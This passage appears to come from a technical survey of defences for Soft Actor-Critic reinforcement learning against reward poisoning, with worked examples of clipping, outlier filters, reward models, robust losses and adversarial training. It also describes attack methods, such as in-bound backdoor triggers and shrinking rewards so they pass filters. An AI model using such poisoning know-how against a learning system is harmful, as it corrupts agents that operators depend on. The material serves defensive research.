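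Adding noise to artificial linear tasks showed how errors in the task description affect the test. With the most noise in the reward weights, the label stayed correct at least 98% of the time for clearly vulnerable and clearly robust tasks, but only 60% of the time for tasks near the boundary. Even small errors in the features often changed the label. This is a serious limitation for SAC, whose networks don't provide a fixed list of features to put into the test.

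## Detecting and limiting false rewards

A defence can act on the reward before SAC stores it, on the transitions in the replay buffer, on the critics' loss or on the choice of policy. The direct evidence for SAC comes from an experiment in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* that discarded transitions with unusual rewards. Researchers have also tested learned reward models, cautious policies and training against attackers, mostly with other algorithms or on much smaller problems. For SAC, a robust critic loss, private critics and separate reward sources are only proposals.

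### Bounding the reward

The simplest defence is to enforce the task's own limits. If the robot leg can move at most 1 unit forwards or backwards in a step, SAC can clip every reward to between −1 and 1 before storing it, without any other change to the algorithm.

Clipping works well against rare, extreme changes. In the earlier example, action L is worth 1 and action R is worth −1, but replacing 1% of the rewards with −299 for L and +299 for R made the learner prefer R. Clipping turns those false rewards into −1 and +1, so L still averages 0.98 and R −0.98. The attacker would have to falsify more than half of the rewards to make the learner prefer R. Clipping should also weaken the attacks that Xu and colleagues ran on Hopper, which relied on very large changes.

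Clipping offers less protection when two actions are almost equally good. If two torques truly earn 1.0 and 0.9, replacing just over 5% of the first one's rewards with −1 brings its average below the second's, although switching to the second loses only 0.1 per step. Clipping also does not change false rewards within the limits, such as a reward of 1 that an attacker has lowered to −0.5.

An attacker who can edit more than the reward can attack without exceeding reward limits. *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, 2024) notes that earlier backdoor attacks used rewards far outside the natural range and failed once the learner enforced proper limits. The paper's own attack stays within those limits, inserting the trigger into stored observations and replacing high-return actions in the training data with the action the attacker wants.

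Sometimes SAC doesn't need the reward channel. If the reward is the distance moved and the stored states include the leg's position, the algorithm can compute the reward from those states. This wouldn't have worked for the Minitaur, whose reward depended on a separate motion-capture system.

### Discarding suspect transitions

The filter in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* first clips each reward to between −2 and 2. If the clipped reward is more than two standard deviations from the mean of recently accepted rewards, SAC discards the whole transition. The first ten rewards set the starting mean and standard deviation, so they have to be genuine. Losing a transition does little harm in itself, because SAC doesn't need complete episodes.

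Tashman and Cherkaoui tested the filter on a simulated radio network with ten random seeds. The attacker reversed the sign of the reward whenever the agent was doing well. The learning curve was higher and more stable with the filter, and a stricter limit of one standard deviation also worked. As in their disagreement study, the curves may show the altered rewards. If so, discarding the reversed ones would raise the curve even if the agent behaved no better.

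Reversed rewards are also easy to detect. Suppose true rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A reversed reward of −1.5 is ten standard deviations from the mean, but a reward of 1.5 that the attacker shrinks by 10%, to 1.35, is only half a standard deviation away and passes the filter. In the same paper, shrinking rewards sometimes suppressed learning more than reversing them did, but the defence experiment tested only reversal. The paper's suggestion that the filter can handle shifts, bursts and random changes is therefore untested.

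The filter can also reject genuine rewards. If SAC finds a much better stride for the leg, the first high rewards look like outliers and are discarded, even though they are the most useful evidence for learning. The limits can tighten over time because the filter updates them using only accepted rewards. For normally distributed rewards, a limit of two standard deviations rejects about 5% of genuine rewards at first and eventually about 15%. A limit of one standard deviation keeps shrinking, because the accepted rewards always vary less than the rewards used to set it. The experiment found no such harm, but it tested only one attack on one task.

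The paper rates the filter as needing minimal computation and being very easy to integrate, but it does not measure running times. These ratings seem fair, since the filter only has to keep a running mean and standard deviation. Similar methods in supervised learning, which remove outliers, stop some poisoning attacks but generally leave the learner vulnerable to others.

### Replacing rewards with a model's predictions

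SAC could estimate what a suspicious reward should have been instead of discarding it. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) train a separate network that takes the state, action and next state, and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall into each of several intervals. If the observed reward falls outside the most likely interval, the method shifts it into that interval.

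Suppose the leg makes nearly the same movement ten times. Nine rewards are 1.0 and an attacker has lowered the tenth to −0.5. A model that predicts the average gives 0.85. The interval model estimates the typical reward as 1.0 and raises the false one by 1.5, restoring its original value of 1.0.

Wide intervals give coarse corrections and narrow ones need more data, so Chen and colleagues train several models with different numbers of intervals and choose between them using their prediction losses. In 44 of 48 combinations of task and reward disturbance, their methods achieved the highest return or came within 5% of it. The best earlier method did so in 11.

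Two of the earlier methods work only in narrower cases:

- **Reward Estimation** predicts the average reward. This reduces noise but assumes that the disturbance leaves the best policy unchanged.
- **Surrogate Reward** corrects for known error rates but needs a fixed list of possible rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and 20% are reversed, it replaces each observed 1 with 1.33 and each 0 with −0.33. The averages are then correct, but individual rewards vary more.

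Chen and colleagues designed their framework to work with any reinforcement learning algorithm. In SAC, it could replace the stored reward each time training draws a transition, so the rewards for old transitions would improve as the model did. This would keep SAC from reusing the same false reward hundreds of times.

The framework assumes that the disturbance is random and depends only on the true reward. An attacker who targets particular torques, or waits for the critics to disagree, breaks this assumption. If six of the ten rewards for one movement were false, the model would treat −0.5 as typical and change the four true rewards to match.

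### Changing the critics' loss

SAC's critics minimise a squared error, which gives large errors a disproportionate influence. The Huber loss is a more robust alternative because it squares small errors but grows only linearly for larger ones.

Suppose ten transitions from almost the same state and torque should all have a target of 10.54, but an attacker has subtracted 50 from one reward. With squared error, the critics' estimate settles 5 too low. With a Huber loss that switches from squared to linear at an error of 1, it settles only 0.11 too low. If the attacker subtracts 1.5 instead, the estimates are 0.15 and 0.11 too low, so the Huber loss hardly helps.

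The larger drawback is that a robust loss also underweights real but rare events. If the leg does fall once in ten attempts and loses 50, the correct estimate is 5.54, but the Huber loss gives 10.43, so the actor would favour a dangerous torque. The Bellman equation requires the average return, so any loss function that underweights extreme outcomes can make the critics wrong even when nobody has altered a reward.

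### Keeping the critics' estimates private

The attack by Tashman and Cherkaoui needs both critics' estimates at every step. An operator can withhold them without affecting learning by keeping the critics off shared dashboards and remote services. The fast adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues analysed also relies on access to the learner's values.

Keeping the critics private doesn't protect against attacks that use only states, actions and rewards. An attacker who sees every transition could also train a substitute pair of critics. Their starting weights would differ from those of the real pair, but the two substitutes would probably disagree with each other in many of the same places as the real critics do, because both pairs would lack data there. Tashman and Cherkaoui didn't test hidden or substitute critics.

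### Choosing a policy that allows for the attack

The optimisation-based defence leaves the false rewards in place and chooses a policy that limits the damage. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make a particular policy look better than every alternative by at least a fixed margin. If an alternative trails by exactly this margin, the attacker may have changed the rewards to create that gap.

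Take one state with two torques. Torque A truly earns 1 and torque B earns 0, but the attacker wants B to look better by 0.1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, lowers A to 0.45 and raises B to 0.55. The defender sees only these two numbers, but can reason as follows:

1. B leads by exactly 0.1, so this may be the result of an attack.
2. The smallest attack moves both rewards by the same amount, x. The true rewards are therefore 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, where x could be zero or any positive number.
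3. A policy that favours B could do arbitrarily badly if x is large.
4. Choosing A and B equally often earns 0.5 for every x, which is the best guarantee available.

The defended policy truly earns 0.5. Without the defence, the agent would choose B and earn 0.

With multiple states, the same reasoning applies to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. A policy's score is its discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. The defence picks the policy with the highest score under the poisoned rewards, from among those whose score would not drop under any plausible correction to the rewards. A standard solver can find this policy efficiently when there are few states.

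The defence guarantees that the policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In a chain of four states, it raised the true score from −0.42 to 0.03, while the best policy scored 0.34. It also improved the true score in tasks with 9 and 18 states if the defender's upper limit on the attacker's margin was high enough.

Despite the guarantee, the defended policy can do worse than the attacker's. Banihashem and colleagues prove a limit on the defended policy's loss under a condition on how often the policies visit each state. If the condition fails, the defence does worse than no defence for some true rewards, by an arbitrarily large amount.

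Choosing the upper limit on the margin is also difficult. If it is too low, the defence returns exactly the policy the attacker wanted, and if it is too high, the defence may reject the best policy when nobody has attacked. An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it, though this requires larger changes to the rewards.

In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic let the defender adjust this kind of setting repeatedly while the attacker adapts. They prove that defences that ignore the attack's structure can fall behind the best choice in hindsight at a constant rate. With their method, the total shortfall grows only with the square root of time. They tested it in three environments.

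SAC doesn't meet the requirements of the 2021 defence, which needs a finite list of states and actions, known transition probabilities and the complete poisoned reward function. The robot leg has continuous states and torques, and SAC learns only from sampled transitions. Noise is also a problem because it hides the exact margins that reveal an attack. When Banihashem and colleagues added noise after the attack, the defence still helped, but less. A looser test for equal margins made the defence more resistant to noise but could worsen the policy when there was none. They left neural networks to future work.

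### Training against attackers

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer to recognise and work around false rewards. The transformer reads a history of states, actions and rewards and chooses the next action. It uses this history to adapt to a new task without changing its weights.

Training uses many related tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to lower the transformer's true return by falsifying some rewards under a soft budget, and the transformer learns to predict the best action from the poisoned history. An oracle supplies the correct action, so false rewards never enter the training labels. In bandit tasks with learned attackers, the method significantly outperformed both standard algorithms and algorithms designed to resist corrupted rewards. It also did well against attackers that adapted during the test and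 in tasks with several states.

The method doesn't transfer directly to SAC, because SAC's actor takes only the current state as input and its critics learn from the rewards under attack. To use it, a designer would need:

- a policy that reads past rewards as well as the current state
- many training tasks similar to the one where the robot will work
- clean access to those tasks
- optimal or nearly optimal actions to learn from
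- training attackers that resemble the real one

SAC could help meet the fourth requirement by learning good policies in a trusted simulator. The transformer would then do the learning on the real robot, so this approach would replace SAC there rather than protect it.

### Giving each critic separate evidence

Standard SAC can't use critic disagreement as a reliable alarm, because both critics learn from the same false rewards. Bouhaddi and Adi, in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose training across several environments, assuming that an attacker cannot falsify every reward in all of them. Their method averages the learned values and raises an alarm if rewards vary between environments much more than expected. Subtracting the same amount from every reward in every environment wouldn't trigger the alarm, because the variance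 would stay the same.

Bouhaddi and Adi assume deep Q-learning with finite sets of states and actions, and they report no experimental results for the method. Their 2024 follow-up, *When Rewards Deceive: Counteracting Reward Poisoning on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combines multi-environment training with variance-based detection, according to *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*. That description doesn't mention SAC, so it provides no evidence that the method works with SAC.

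SAC could apply the same idea by giving its critics different reward sources. Suppose the leg has two independent distance sensors and each critic learns from one of them. If an attacker controls only one sensor, the critics' estimates should differ more and more. Both critics can still use every transition, so the leg needs no extra practice. However, comparing the two sensor readings directly would reveal the problem before a critic learned from the false rewards.

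Each critic would also need its own target, because the shared minimum would pass a falsely low estimate from one critic to the other. Still using the minimum to limit overestimation would require two critics per sensor, or four in total.

If there is no second sensor, the two critics could learn from different transitions. Data from two robots with separate reward channels would be more informative than a random split of one robot's data, because a persistent attacker would affect both halves of the split equally. Suppose an attacker subtracts 1.5 from one in eight rewards on one robot, which lowers its average reward by about 0.19. If rewards for similar actions have a standard deviation of 1, chance alone typically makes the two robots' averages differ by 0.14 after 100 such actions on each robot and by 0.045 after 1,000. The attack is therefore hard to distinguish from chance after 100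 actions but clear after 1,000.

Giving each critic separate transitions also slows learning, because each gets half the data and training may need twice as many transitions in total. For the Minitaur, that could mean four hours of walking instead of two. Separate replay buffers were also a disadvantage in the Atari experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues. An alarm would not identify which source is false, so the operator would have to investigate unless a third source allowed a majority vote.

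*COPA* tested data separation in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. It trains a policy on each partition of the data, combines the policies and certifies how many poisoned trajectories the result can tolerate. If five policies vote 4 to 1 for an action, for example, corrupting one partition cannot change the outcome. This protection would be weaker in SAC, which collects its own data. A false reward in one partition could change the actor's behaviour, and therefore the new transitions that enter every other partition.
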